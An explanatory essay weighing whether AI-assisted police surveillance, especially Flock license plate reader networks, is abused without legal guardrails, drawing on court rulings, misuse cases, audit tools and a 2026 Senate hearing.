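# Is AI-Enabled Government Surveillance Likely to Be Abused Without Legal Guardrails? The Record of Police Technology

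## What counts as surveillance, abuse and a legal guardrail

Government surveillance is the systematic collection and searching of information about people by public authorities. It covers both a detective following one suspect and a database of where millions of cars have been. Databases of that size are recent. Cameras, phones and apps now record most people's movements whether or not anyone suspects them of a crime, and officers can search many of those records from a desk. Artificial intelligence (AI) does much of this collecting and searching by reading plates on moving cars, comparing faces, and finding vehicles that fit a description.

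Critics expect officials to abuse AI surveillance tools wherever the law leaves them free to do so. Police and vendors mostly answer that abuse is rare and is caught under existing rules. The record of American police technology can help settle the factual part of this dispute, but part of it is about definitions. People can agree on everything that happened in a case and still disagree on whether it was abuse, or whether any law restricted it.

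### One system, from camera to conclusion

An automated license plate reader (ALPR) is a camera system that records passing plates, with the time and place, in a searchable database. Like most surveillance systems, it works in four stages: collection, storage, search and inference.

License plate cameras are mounted on light poles, traffic signals, buildings and bridges, or on police cars and contractors' vehicles. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* (2024), the camera photographs each passing vehicle, an algorithm finds the plate and converts it to text, and the system stores the result with the date, time and GPS position. It can also record the vehicle's type and color. Cost is no longer much of an obstacle, because although a new device costs $15,000 or $20,000 by some estimates, software that reads plates from an existing camera can cost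 as little as $50. The Washington Post's investigation *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* reports that Flock Safety, the most prominent vendor, put its own network at more than 120,000 cameras and 20 billion plate scans a month.

Storage turns a camera into a tracking system, because a stored plate lets police see where a car was before they had any interest in it. Flock Safety's customers own the data their cameras record. In August 2026 the company announced that it was cutting the standard retention period from 30 days to seven, as Fortune (2026) reported, with longer storage for evidence in a numbered case. Sharing matters as much as storage time, because Flock's national lookup lets an officer search for a complete plate across the cameras of every police department that has opted in. The company has switched the lookup off in states such as California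 that forbid sharing across state lines.

One way police use the plates that cameras record is to check them automatically against a hot list, a list of plates they want to find. A fact sheet by the Legislative Analysis and Public Policy Association (2025) says these lists usually include stolen vehicles and cars connected with kidnappings, AMBER alerts (public bulletins about abducted children), drug cases or possible terrorism. The FBI supplies much of this information from its national crime database and updates it twice a day. When a camera reads a listed plate, the system can alert an officer at once. According to the Congressional Research Service, a match alone does not give the officer probable cause for an arrest; the officer must first confirm that the record is accurate and current.

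The other way is a manual query, in which an officer types a plate number, picks a reason from a drop-down menu and can add a case number. No judge takes part. Officers can also search without a plate number, using what Flock calls a "vehicle fingerprint." The Washington Post's example is any white minivan with bumper stickers.

Each query leaves an entry in the audit log, the stored record of who searched a system, when, for what and with what stated reason. *How to Request Audit Logs*, a guide from Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects police search logs, lists the fields in one version of Flock's log. The fields include the officer's name and agency, the plate, the number of cameras, the time frame, the filters, the reason, the case number and any text prompt, though that version blanks out names and plates. The log is good evidence that a search took place but weaker evidence of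 why, because the officer supplies the reason. In a Wisconsin case that The Washington Post describes, an officer labeled searches for his then-girlfriend's car as "welfare" checks, according to the criminal complaint. He has pleaded not guilty.

Inference comes last, and an Oklahoma traffic stop shows how police can base suspicion on it. Smalley (2026) recounts the stop in *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence*. In May 2026, a Tulsa County deputy saw a car with a California plate change lanes without signaling. He searched Flock's national database and found that the car had traveled widely over the past month. He stopped it, searched Flock again, questioned the driver, Melisa Kyle, about the sightings, and then searched the car, where he found a large quantity of methamphetamine. The database had returned more than fifty sightings in several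 states, none of which pointed to a crime on its own. The deputy drew his suspicion from the pattern. This is a small case of profiling, which means inferring traits, habits or risk about a person from combined data. A seven-day retention period would have limited him to a week of sightings instead of a month.

### Four things that people call abuse

*The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), compiled by civil liberties lawyers at the Institute for Justice, catalogs more than 100 incidents involving automated license plate readers, including romantic stalking, wrongful stops and use outside law enforcement. These incidents have different causes, so a rule that prevents one kind may not prevent another.

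Personal misuse occurs when an employee searches official data for private reasons. Some officers, for example, have used license plate readers to stalk former partners. Hardly anyone defends this, but people disagree about how common it is and who catches it.

Officers who act on a false match may have no bad motive. The camera misreads a character, or the hot list still includes a stolen car that its owner got back last week, and police stop an innocent driver because they treated the alert as proof. A law that restricts searches to proper purposes does not prevent this, because the purpose was proper. Requiring officers to verify alerts helps, and so does counting the errors. Audit rules in Austin, Texas, cover the number of matches on manually entered plates that further investigation did not support.

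Political targeting is surveillance of people because of their views, associations or opposition to those in power. It can be hard to find in a log, since a query about a protester's car looks like any other query. Senior officials are also more likely to want political targeting than personal misuse. A police chief has strong reason to discipline an officer who stalks an ex-wife, but much less reason to expose a search that the chief or the mayor asked for.

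Function creep is an agency's use of a tool or dataset for purposes beyond those for which it was adopted. People disagree about whether this is abuse. According to the Congressional Research Service, plate readers began as a tool against car theft, and agencies now use them to investigate many kinds of crime and to look for missing or kidnapped people. The International Association of Chiefs of Police also lists traffic compliance, which includes tolls and fines. The City of Raleigh, in *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?*, credits the system with helping to recover 87 stolen vehicles in 2025 and to locate six missing people. A resident who accepted the cameras because of car theft is unlikely to object to their use in finding missing people, but might object strongly if they were used to issue fines.

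Defenders of new uses can fairly say that police have always found new uses for old tools, and that a lawful use that solves crimes is justified. The critics' better argument is about consent. A town council weighs a system's cost and intrusion against the purpose proposed at the time, and if that purpose can change later without another vote, the first vote did little to limit how the system is used. Whether the law allows a new use, and whether anyone outside the agency had a say in it, are therefore better tests of abuse than whether the use is new.

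### What makes a rule a legal guardrail

A legal guardrail is a binding rule that someone outside the agency can enforce. It sets out who may collect or search data, for what purpose and with whose approval, and the penalty for breaking the rule. The main kinds of guardrail apply at different times.

| Guardrail | What it requires | In a plate-reader network |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant | A judge's approval before the search, on probable cause | The officer asks a judge before pulling a month of sightings |
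| Purpose limit | Searches only for ends that the law lists | Stolen cars and kidnappings, say, but not unpaid fines |
| Retention limit | Deletion after a fixed time | Old sightings are gone before anyone thinks to look |
| Outside audit | Review of the log by someone the agency does not control | An inspector checks stated reasons against case files |
| Penalty | A consequence for an unlawful search | Prosecution, dismissal, or loss of the evidence in court |
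| Notice | Word to the person searched, at least afterward | The driver learns of the search and can complain |

Unlike the other guardrails, a retention limit does not depend on anyone's honesty, because an officer cannot search data that the system has deleted. Other remedies depend on notice, which is easy to overlook. Some of the women in The Washington Post's investigation did not learn that officers had tracked them until internal-affairs investigators called or they looked up their own plates on a third-party website.

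Many of the rules now in force look like guardrails but don't meet the definition. Raleigh's police department requires a case number, warrant number, dispatch number or similar identifier for every search. That rule is sensible, but it is department policy, which the department can rewrite. In August 2026, Flock Safety's *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* announced that misuse detection would become mandatory for every customer. Fortune reported that the software locks out a user whose searches look abnormal until the agency has done an internal review, and that officers must enter a code tying each search to a case, with overrides for emergencies. These controls may work well, but Flock, as the vendor, can withdraw them, and a person whom an officer has tracked cannot go to court to enforce them. Austin is an intermediate case because a resolution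 fixes what the audits must cover, but the police department's own risk unit carries out the quarterly audit.

Other laws still apply in places without a plate-reader law. Prosecutors have used general statutes on stalking and computer crime against officers who misused the systems. But these statutes mostly don't cover ordinary on-duty searches that no judge approved and no one will review.

The claim that guardrails are "absent" can mean at least three things. One is that no rule exists. For example, no federal statute governs police use of license-plate readers. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use of Automated License Plate* (September 2026) found only general federal laws on investigations and a patchwork of state laws. Members of Congress have introduced bills to change this. H.R. 9716, for instance, would require federal agencies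 to get a warrant from a federal judge before using data from state and local systems.

Other jurisdictions have rules with gaps. A sheriff in Jerome County, Idaho, used a plate-reader system to search for his wife's car several times a day, according to his successor, and argued that he was testing the system's reliability. The state's attorney general told The Washington Post that his office could not prosecute because Idaho does not treat plate-reader misuse as a standalone crime. He called this a "gap in the law" and is working with legislators to close it.

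In other cases, a rule exists but nobody enforces it. Police departments promise in their contracts with Flock to use the system only for "bona fide investigations," yet the Post found that many of them did little to oversee their officers' searches. One side can cite an officer who breaks an unenforced rule as an example of what happens without guardrails, while the other can cite the same officer to show how little a written rule achieves. The remedy may be a new statute, an amendment or a paid auditor, depending on whether the rule was missing, inadequate or unenforced.

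### The constitutional baseline in the United States

With no statute on the subject, the national limit on these searches is the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution. It forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures" and allows warrants only on probable cause and with a particular description of what police will search. A court first asks whether the police conducted a "search". Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), the test has been whether the government intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. If it did, the court asks whether the search was reasonable, which usually means whether the police had a valid warrant. If it did not, the inquiry typically ends and the police need no warrant, as the Congressional Research Service's *Automated License Plate Readers* (2025) explains.

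Two later cases removed a large class of records from that protection. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in checks and deposit slips held by the bank, and in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) it held the same for the numbers a telephone subscriber dials. The Court reasoned that people who hand information to a company take the risk that the company will pass it on to the government, a principle lawyers call the third-party doctrine. Applied without limits, the doctrine would cover nearly everything on a modern phone, since apps send almost all of it to company servers.

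*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the third-party doctrine. Police investigating a string of robberies had obtained, without a warrant, a suspect's cell-site records, which show roughly where a phone is each time it connects to the network. The Court held that accessing seven days of these records was a search. It declined to apply the doctrine because the records were far more revealing than checks or dialed numbers, and because people don't really choose to share them, since phones produce them automatically and are hard to live without. The Court did not decide whether accessing records for a shorter period would also be a search.

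The U.S. Supreme Court answered that question in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided 6–3 on June 29, 2026. After a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in 2019, police obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the phones that were near a place at a given time. Google's Location History recorded a phone's position roughly every two minutes, to within about 20 meters. Google gave police anonymous data on 19 users inside a circle with a 150-meter radius, then two hours of movements for nine of them, then the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search and that Chatrie had chosen to turn Location History on.

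Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion rejected both arguments. She reasoned that even a short window can show who went to a psychiatrist, a gun show or a political rally, and that the intrusion is no smaller when police can pick the few hours they want out of a complete record. On whether users had chosen to share the data, she noted that Google repeatedly prompted them to switch the feature on and that nearly everything people do on a smartphone involves a similar opt-in. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search but would have based the result on Chatrie's property interest in his own records. Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, would have applied the third-party doctrine, and he pointed out that Google had since moved the data onto users' own devices, so police could not repeat this procedure.

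The Court left the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, to decide whether the warrant was valid, which depends on whether each of its three steps had probable cause and enough particularity. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have held the second and third steps unlawful because officers chose whom to look at more closely without returning to a judge. The Fourth Circuit must also consider whether the evidence is admissible even if the warrant was invalid, because police relied on it in good faith. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that the evidence will stand, so Chatrie may gain nothing from the ruling. The case did not address requests for everyone who typed a given search term, on which courts in Colorado and Pennsylvania had already disagreed, or face recognition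 requests. The law firm Paul, Weiss expects litigation over both. The ruling also concerned only data that police demand from a company, though agencies buy such data as well.

*Chatrie* also did not settle the law on plate readers. Before that decision, trial courts had mostly allowed warrantless searches of the databases, reasoning that a car on a public road is in plain view. On October 1, 2026, Judge Sara Hill relied on *Chatrie* to throw out the evidence against Melisa Kyle, and held that police need a warrant for at least some searches of a car's history. In late November, Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, found that reasoning unpersuasive. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reports that Lewis held that the system gives only snapshots of a car that happens to pass a camera, and that a court may not speculate about what the system might become.

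Each judge can find support in Kagan's opinion. Its point about selecting a few hours from a vast database fits Flock well. But the opinion also distinguished *United States v. Knotts* (1983), in which police followed a car with a radio beeper. It did so partly because that surveillance stayed on public roads, where most plate readers also operate. Two weeks before the Alabama decision, law professor Matthew Tokson's *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (2026) took recent cases as a sign that the cameras are unconstitutional. That conclusion now looks premature. The question is before the Sixth Circuit in *United States v. Sturdivant*. *We're Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches* (Crocker, 2026) sets out the case for a warrant there on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group.

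Even a win for that side would cover only part of the system. Hill's objection was to the search of a long history. According to the Congressional Research Service, the first reading of a plate in plain view is ordinarily not a search. The cameras themselves and the hot-list alerts would therefore probably remain outside the Fourth Amendment, and legislatures would have to set any limits on them.

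## The case that abuse should be expected

The groups pressing hardest for such limits disagree about much else. The Institute for Justice and the Cato Institute, a think tank, are libertarian. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) have more allies on the left, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation works on digital rights. In 2026 they all made much the same argument, that when officials can search personal data and nobody outside the agency checks them, some will abuse it. The argument does not depend on police officers being worse than other people. Demand Progress, an advocacy group, applies it to administrations of both parties and concludes that no official should have warrantless access to Americans' private communications.

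### Access, cost, secrecy and self-policing

The case for expecting abuse starts with the number of people who can search license plate reader data. Flock Safety alone has contracts with more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies, according to the privacy group EPIC (2026). Michael Soyfer, a lawyer who represents residents suing San Jose and Norfolk over their cameras, says in the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* that these systems put people's movements "in the hands of every officer." Without a warrant requirement, he says, this "predictably" leads to stalking. Access can extend beyond officers. A 911 dispatcher in Mansfield, Ohio, found a woman through Flock cameras, asked for her number and later resigned. A Milwaukee officer allegedly tracked his partner and one of the partner's exes nearly 180 times in two months.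 The department later took Flock access away from most officers, which suggests many of them could do their jobs without it.

Searches also take little effort. In spoken testimony to a House subcommittee, Guariglia (2026), an analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, said that privacy once depended largely on the practical difficulty of watching people, which took hundreds of employees.

The person searched rarely finds out, and so can rarely challenge the search. In written answers to senators, Goitein (2026), who directs the Brennan Center's national security program, contrasts this with older kinds of search. Police who search a house must give the target a copy of the warrant and a list of what they took. The government must notify the target of a wiretap within 90 days of its end, unless it shows good cause for delay. The two people in the Milwaukee case learned of the searches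 only because they looked up their own plates on Have I Been Flocked.

Finally, the people who would punish misuse usually work for the same agency as the person who committed it. "The police cannot police themselves," Robert Frommer, another of the firm's lawyers, says in an Institute for Justice statement (2026). In Creve Coeur, Illinois, the police chief resigned after allegedly using the department's cameras to follow his ex-wife and telling other officers to track her. His deputy chief, who allegedly stalked the same woman, also resigned. An officer who wanted to report the misuse would have had to bypass both of them.

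Goitein argues that the framers of the Constitution required a warrant from a neutral magistrate because they understood that the executive branch could not be neutral about the limits of its own power.

Agencies can also get rid of their own watchdogs. *FISA Reauthorization Fearmongering and Disinformation Kicks Into Overdrive* (Eddington, 2026) describes two recent cases involving Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual court orders. This collection also captures their conversations with Americans. In May 2025, FBI Director Kash Patel disbanded the audit office that had uncovered 278,000 improper searches of that data and gave its duties to a division that mainly investigates agent misconduct and shootings. Four months earlier, President Trump had fired three members of the independent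 board that reviews such programs, leaving it without enough members to open an investigation. A district court ruled the firings unlawful, and the government appealed.

### When misuse pays

None of these writers uses a formula, but their premises fit a simple one, much like the model economists use for crime. Misuse pays when

*benefit > effort + (chance of detection × penalty)*

The benefit of a search is whatever it is worth to the person making it. Wide access increases the number of people who might find a search worth the effort and risk. Abuse takes less effort when searches are easy. Secrecy reduces the chance of detection, and self-policing can reduce both that chance and the penalty.

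Suppose an officer wants to know where a former partner has been driving. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the information is worth $300 to him, and the effort of typing the plate is equivalent to losing $1. Each search has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being caught, and losing his job would cost him $100,000, so his expected penalty is $100. Including the effort, his expected loss is $101, which is less than the $300 he gains from searching. The table changes one of these numbers at a time.

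| Guardrail | Term it changes | Invented change | Benefit | Total cost | Does the search still pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | $300 | $101 | Yes |
| Retention limit | Benefit | $300 to $150 | $150 | $101 | Yes |
| Warrant | Effort | $1 to $500 | $300 | $600 | No |
| Outside audit | Chance of detection | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | $300 | $1,001 | No |
| Notice to the driver | Chance of detection | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2 | $300 | $50,001 | No |
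| Heavier penalty | Penalty | $100,000 to $200,000 | $300 | $201 | Yes |

Different numbers would give different results, but some of the pattern is general. Doubling a penalty does little when the chance of detection is tiny. A retention limit removes old sightings, but an officer can still find out where someone is tonight. The table leaves out purpose limits because they determine whether a search is a violation in the first place. Without one, there may be no penalty at all, as Idaho's attorney general found in the case of the sheriff who searched for his wife's car.

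The warrant row depends on the assumption that the software refuses to run a search without a warrant, because a warrant law makes a stalker's search harder only if it does. If officers can still type in any plate, the law mostly helps by making abuse easier to detect, since a search with no warrant number stands out in the log. Congress has bills that would require warrants, including H.R. 8470, which would apply to searches of certain data held by third parties. The Congressional Research Service notes that the bill's exceptions do not cover plate-reader data.

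According to the Institute for Justice, nearly all the officers in its stalking cases faced criminal charges and lost their jobs, but most of the cases came out because victims complained, and internal investigations first uncovered only a few. If those cases are typical, the penalty is already severe, and the weak part of deterrence is the chance of getting caught. They may not be typical, though, because a case that ends in an arrest is much more likely to reach the news than one that ends in a quiet reprimand.

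Known cases probably also overrepresent officers who search often. At the invented detection rate of 1 in 1,000 per search, an officer who makes 180 searches has about a one-in-six chance of getting caught, compared with 1 in 1,000 for one who makes a single search.

The model supports outside audits more than the Institute for Justice does. In the Institute for Justice's *Public Interest Law Firm Releases New Page Tracking License Plate Reader Abuse* (2026), Frommer argues that supervisor approval and log reviews would at most catch some misusers after they have done the damage. Later detection doesn't undo the harm to the person already tracked, but it can still prevent abuse, because an officer who expects someone to read the log has a reason not to search at all. Frommer's complaint about Norfolk is harder to answer. He says the people responsible for audits there are too short-staffed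 to review the records effectively, and audits won't deter officers who know that.

The model assumes that officers weigh risks against benefits, and some plainly don't. Prosecutors in Lufkin, Texas, accuse an officer of searching more than 10,000 times for his ex-girlfriend and people she knew, on a system that records every search. He may have been confident that nobody would check the records. If he didn't consider the risk at all, a heavier penalty would have made no difference, but software that blocked the searches would have stopped him.

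Honest police work also changes when searches take almost no effort, because it then makes sense to run a query even if it will probably find nothing. Goitein calls this a fishing expedition and considers it a harm even when the official's motive is legitimate. She notes that FBI agents usually search Section 702 data at the earliest stages of an inquiry, when they may have little evidence. A defender of the practice would call it following up a lead. The model gives a reason why these searches are common, but no way to decide whether they are abuse.

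### Why uses spread

Function creep can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, so the case for expecting it rests on how institutions make decisions. Suppose a city buys cameras to find stolen cars. The purchase is the expensive step and usually the one that needs a vote. Once the cameras are up, a second use costs very little, so even a slight benefit can seem to justify it. The new use also looks like a small change, because officials compare it with what the system did last year and have half forgotten what the council originally approved. No one has to ask the council again, because it approved the cameras and not a particular use of them.

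Soon after San Diego installed "environmental sensors" on its streetlights, police began using video from them under policies the department wrote itself, according to a commentary in Voice of San Diego.

The sociologist Gary Marx wrote about creeping surveillance in 1988, but Koops (2021) observes in *The concept of function creep* that hundreds of publications a year used the term "function creep" and none had analyzed it. He defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity." Each step is too small to attract attention, but together the steps change what the system is for. People can reasonably disagree about whether the result is proper, and critics who call it creep are demanding the debate that the small steps avoided.

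Koops connects the idea to several older ones, including policy spillovers, in which a measure in one field leads to measures in another, and ratchet effects, which make a change easier to introduce than to reverse. Ratchet effects fit police databases well because a department that relies on a particular use of a database will see ending that use as a loss.

This theory predicts that uses will spread, but it does not show that the new uses are bad. Marx (2015), in *Surveillance Studies*, holds that whether surveillance is good or bad depends on context and conduct.

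In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Kornweitz argues that Koops still treats creep too much as an exception. He says developers build face recognition and similar systems for reuse, so creep is how these systems normally operate. He doubts Koops's remedy, which is to assess a system regularly, ask its operators to justify each change and adjust it where necessary. He also has some doubts about laws that limit what data can be used for. European law requires organizations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes," but police and intelligence agencies with broad mandates can override this requirement on national security grounds.

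Kornweitz's main example is weaker than his argument. When the UN World Food Programme announced a partnership with Palantir, a data company with ties to US intelligence, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared reprisals from the Assad government, although Palantir had no access to personal data. Their fear was reasonable, but nobody had put a system to a new use. Almost every database would be an example of function creep if the possibility of a new use were enough.

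Civil-liberties groups also expect creep because the officials who approve a power do not control who inherits it. Hamadanchy (2026), in *Statement of Kia Hamadanchy*, told House members on behalf of the ACLU that tools Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses against one group will very likely spread to other federal agencies. He also warned that the next administration will inherit today's surveillance powers and probably expand them. Official assurances offer little protection. Eddington cites a 2024 law that greatly widened the range of businesses the government can compel to help with Section 702 surveillance. The Justice Department promised in a letter to apply the law narrowly, but Senator Ron Wyden pointed out that the promise binds neither the current administration nor any later one.

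Catching and punishing individual officers does little about creep, because the new use is often allowed. A rule that makes the agency seek permission again helps more. Huddleston (2026), in *The AI Policy Questions in the Underlying Issues of the Anthropic-Pentagon Case*, finds a model in a 2002 law that bars federal agencies from disclosing data they collected for statistical purposes in a form that identifies someone, unless that person consents. She argues that similar limits could stop one agency from misusing data that another collected for a legitimate reason.

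### A tendency without a rate

The incentive model shows which changes make misuse more or less attractive, but not how many officers misuse a system. Nobody knows the chance of detection, and most officers may have no former partner they want to follow, or may be unwilling to follow one even if they could. The Institute for Justice has found dozens of stalking cases and calls its list almost certainly an undercount. That is very likely right, but the size of the undercount can't be determined from the list.

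Some critics of surveillance admit that the rate of abuse is unknown. How often officials abuse Section 702 "remains unknown," according to *Congress Should Be in No Rush To Renew FISA's Section 702 Surveillance* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*. Cato sued for records on the subject in 2024. By June 2026 the government had released none, though the FBI had acknowledged 39,650 potentially relevant pages on noncompliance. In *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein* (2026), Goitein told the Senate that the FBI's violation rate appears to have fallen since Congress changed the rules in 2024. But she cautioned that the bureau did not track searches made with one of its tools, so nobody knows how many of them broke the rules.

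Secrecy also makes the prediction hard to refute, because critics can take many known cases as proof that they were right and few as a sign that the rest are hidden. An outside auditor could test the prediction more fairly by checking a random sample of searches against case files in a place with weak rules. If nearly every search had a genuine case behind it, that would be strong evidence against the prediction, at least for personal misuse.

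Another objection is that the reasoning would apply to any official power. Police officers can make arrests and use force, and tax officials can read people's returns. Some abuse these powers, yet few people think the powers should be abolished for that reason.

Most of these writers accept the comparison, but they point out that other intrusive powers already have outside checks, and they want the same for database searches. Huddleston points to wiretaps, for which police need a court-approved warrant based on probable cause. She thinks this lessens the risk of abuse while keeping the tool available. An arrest is also harder to hide than a database search, because the person arrested knows about it and can complain. Guariglia (2026), in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, asks Congress for judicial oversight, more transparency and a ban on buying personal data in bulk to get around the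 Fourth Amendment, but does not ask it to abolish government use of AI. Some groups go further. EPIC and more than 40 other groups backed a highway bill amendment that would ban plate readers for everything except tolls.

This is a good answer to the objection, but it leaves open how strict the check should be. Goitein says the warrant proposals for Section 702 include exceptions for consent, emergencies and cyber defense, and would block only foreign-intelligence searches that lack probable cause and fit no exception. That standard seems reasonable for searches of someone's emails. It is harder to apply to a detective with a partial plate and a vague description of a car, who may not have probable cause to suspect any particular driver until after the search.

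## The case that abuse is rare and present rules suffice

Police who defend the present system argue that license plate readers solve crimes, that few officers misuse them, and that departments already have the logs and laws to deal with those who do. Christian Quinn, a former police commander in Fairfax County, Virginia, who now advises agencies and technology vendors, told The Washington Post that officers usually need plate information quickly, and that waiting for a warrant could slow the response to an active threat.

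### A price worth paying

Garrett Langley, Flock Safety's chief executive, acknowledges that some officers will misuse his cameras. "We're not going to change humans, and humans make bad decisions," he told the Post. He argued that Flock can make sure officers know they will be held accountable for misuse. At a TED Talk in April 2026, he was asked onstage whether the system's use ever made him uncomfortable. Langley brought up a Georgia police chief who had tracked a former partner, and said the man would have done it "one way or another." He called this "a trade-off that I can make," weighing such cases against the more than one million criminal investigations that Flock says it supported in the previous year.

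The known cases are few next to the number of users. *Cops Are Already Using License Plate Readers to Stalk People* (Hurd, 2026) quotes a Flock spokesperson who called abuse "rare" in June 2026. The company said at the time that it knew of 15 incidents among 140,000 monthly users. David Ulevitch, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm invested in Flock, told the Post in August that the misusers were "an infinitesimally small number" and the problem "truly a nonissue." The Post had by then counted 46 cases involving Flock, or about one for every 3,000 monthly users.

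That share includes only officers who were caught. Flock's June count was also far too low, since many of the cases in the Post's total had already appeared in local news. Within about a week of publishing, the Post had confirmed more than a dozen additional cases.

Langley's trade-off would have another problem even if the count were complete. A million investigations might justify keeping the cameras, but to justify searching them without an outside check, Langley would have to show how many of those investigations the check would have stopped. He would also have to count the harm to people who had no say in the trade-off. Marci Bakely, whose former boyfriend was a Georgia police chief, learned from public search logs that he had looked up her plate and her teenage daughter's roughly 600 times.

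### What the audit log catches

Defenders of the system see the prosecutions as a sign that it works, and Langley has warned other officers, "You will get caught." He told USA Today that police misused databases for decades before Flock existed, and that an officer who abuses Flock is probably abusing every other available system. If he is right, the search log exposes officers who would otherwise have kept their jobs. Ulevitch made the same point about the 40 or so officers in the Post's cases.

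Until 2026, a supervisor usually had to read the search log to catch misuse. In April of that year, Flock released Audit Assistance, an optional tool that, according to Security Systems News, continuously monitors searches and shows administrators patterns that are unusual for their agency. It can flag an officer who looks up the same plate day after day or runs a burst of searches in the middle of the night.

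In Albany, Georgia, the police department fired five officers after the tool flagged signs of misconduct. *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) reports that Savannah fired six employees, four of them officers, and said it had learned of the misuse through the same tool. *Flock tightens rules on police use of its license plate cameras* (Kantra, 2026) adds that the sheriff of Bibb County credited the tool with exposing three deputies, whom his office then arrested. These cases involved 14 people at three agencies, all in Georgia, in about four months. They are good evidence that the tool finds some misusers, and also evidence that these agencies had a good deal of misuse that nobody had noticed.

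Only about a third of Flock's police customers had turned the tool on by August 13, when the company announced that it would require the tool and a case code for each search. Agencies have until the end of 2026 to adopt both. The Washington Post's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026) described an automatic lockout of suspicious users as still under consideration, though Flock Safety said the same day that it would introduce one. The new seven-day retention period is only a default for new police customers, and existing ones keep their current periods, according to Flock Safety's *What Flock's Privacy and Security Updates Mean for Private Sector Customers* (2026).

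Langley told Forbes in 2025 that "no one elected me the police chief of America," which may explain why these controls were optional. He has a point, since a private company is an odd choice to write police policy. He told the Post that he had expected local lawmakers to make the controls compulsory, but they hadn't. By August he wanted more than that. Duffy's *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns* reports that he called, in an interview with CNN, for states to require audits of all police technology and to punish abuse more harshly. That is hard to square with the view that present rules suffice.

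The ACLU (2026) makes the best objection to the audit defense, which is that no independent party has evaluated Audit Assistance. Without knowing how many officers misuse the system, nobody can tell whether the tool catches 95 percent of them or 5 percent. Flock won't disclose its criteria for abnormal behavior, arguing that disclosure would help officers avoid detection. This is a fair reason to withhold the criteria from the public, but not from an outside evaluator.

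If the tool compares searches with an agency's typical use, it will have trouble detecting misuse in an agency where misuse is common. A fired officer in Niceville, Florida, told the Post that "pretty much everybody" there used the system improperly, though his chief said an audit had found only one offender. In any agency, an officer's single search for a former partner during a shift may not look unusual.

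Case codes will help only if somebody checks them. When Flock began blocking searches with impermissible reasons in 2025, the ACLU says, officers found that the system would accept "investigation" or even "hehehe." In 2026, prosecutors charged a North Carolina officer who had allegedly given burglary and traffic matters as the reasons for her searches for her boyfriend's ex-wife. The Record's *Flock tightens privacy controls amid scandals over officer abuse* notes that Flock's announcement did not make clear what would stop an officer from lying. A valid case number is harder to make up than a one-word reason, but an officer could use one from an unrelated case.

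In some towns the Flock administrator who receives the alerts is the police chief, and chiefs are among the people prosecutors have charged. In Milwaukee, prosecutors charged an internal-affairs detective who had been investigating a colleague's misuse of Flock with misusing it himself.

Outsiders have also found cases that departments missed. In Joplin, Missouri, a group called DeFlock Joplin used published logs to find 542 "test" searches that an officer had run over ten months, many of them for his wife's car. The police department then investigated, and the officer no longer works for the city. Bakely first learned that her former boyfriend was using Flock when he told her. A judge later denied her a restraining order for lack of evidence, although the evidence was in a log she could not see. In both cases the log proved the misuse once somebody looked, so Flock is right that it makes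 good evidence, but it did not alert anyone by itself.

### The September 2026 hearing

A Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on Flock's network on September 23, 2026. Its chair, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had invited the chief executives of Flock and three competitors, Axon, Motorola Solutions and Verkada, to testify. None of them did, according to Roll Call's *Flock cameras draw bipartisan concerns at Senate hearing* (2026). A Verkada spokesperson said that the company has no national network and that its customers can see only their own data.

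The only police officer on the witness list in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Always Watching* (2026) was Ross Teeple, the sheriff of Pinal County, Arizona, who had dropped Flock. Teeple told the senators that residents worried the cameras could identify people, and that Flock had assured him the images weren't sharp enough. "I'm looking at camera pictures where I could recognize the person," he said (Figueroa, 2026, *U.S. Senators raise privacy alarms over nationwide AI camera network*). He accused the company of dishonesty. One sheriff can't speak for all American police, and Langley said in August that all 100 chiefs to whom he had previewed his changes supported them.

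The senators were less hostile to the technology than the hearing's title, "Always Watching," might suggest. Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, said she had seen the cameras both help save people and enable abuse in her state. Richard Durbin of Illinois, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, thought a balance between privacy and security was possible but wanted Congress to set it. Hawley criticized the vendors for leaving their customers to police themselves, as Robles (2026) reported in *Flock camera systems receive bipartisan scrutiny from senators*. Flock's defense relies on that arrangement. Hawley also said that the temptation to use so much data would be "absolutely incredible, if not irresistible."

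Lindsey Isaacs, a driver from Palm Coast, Florida, described a harm that no audit for misuse would have caught. A Flock camera had photographed her black Dodge Durango about three miles from a crash that killed three people. A witness had described a maroon Durango, but police arrested her on three counts of vehicular homicide. She spent 13 days in jail before she was released and prosecutors dropped the charges.

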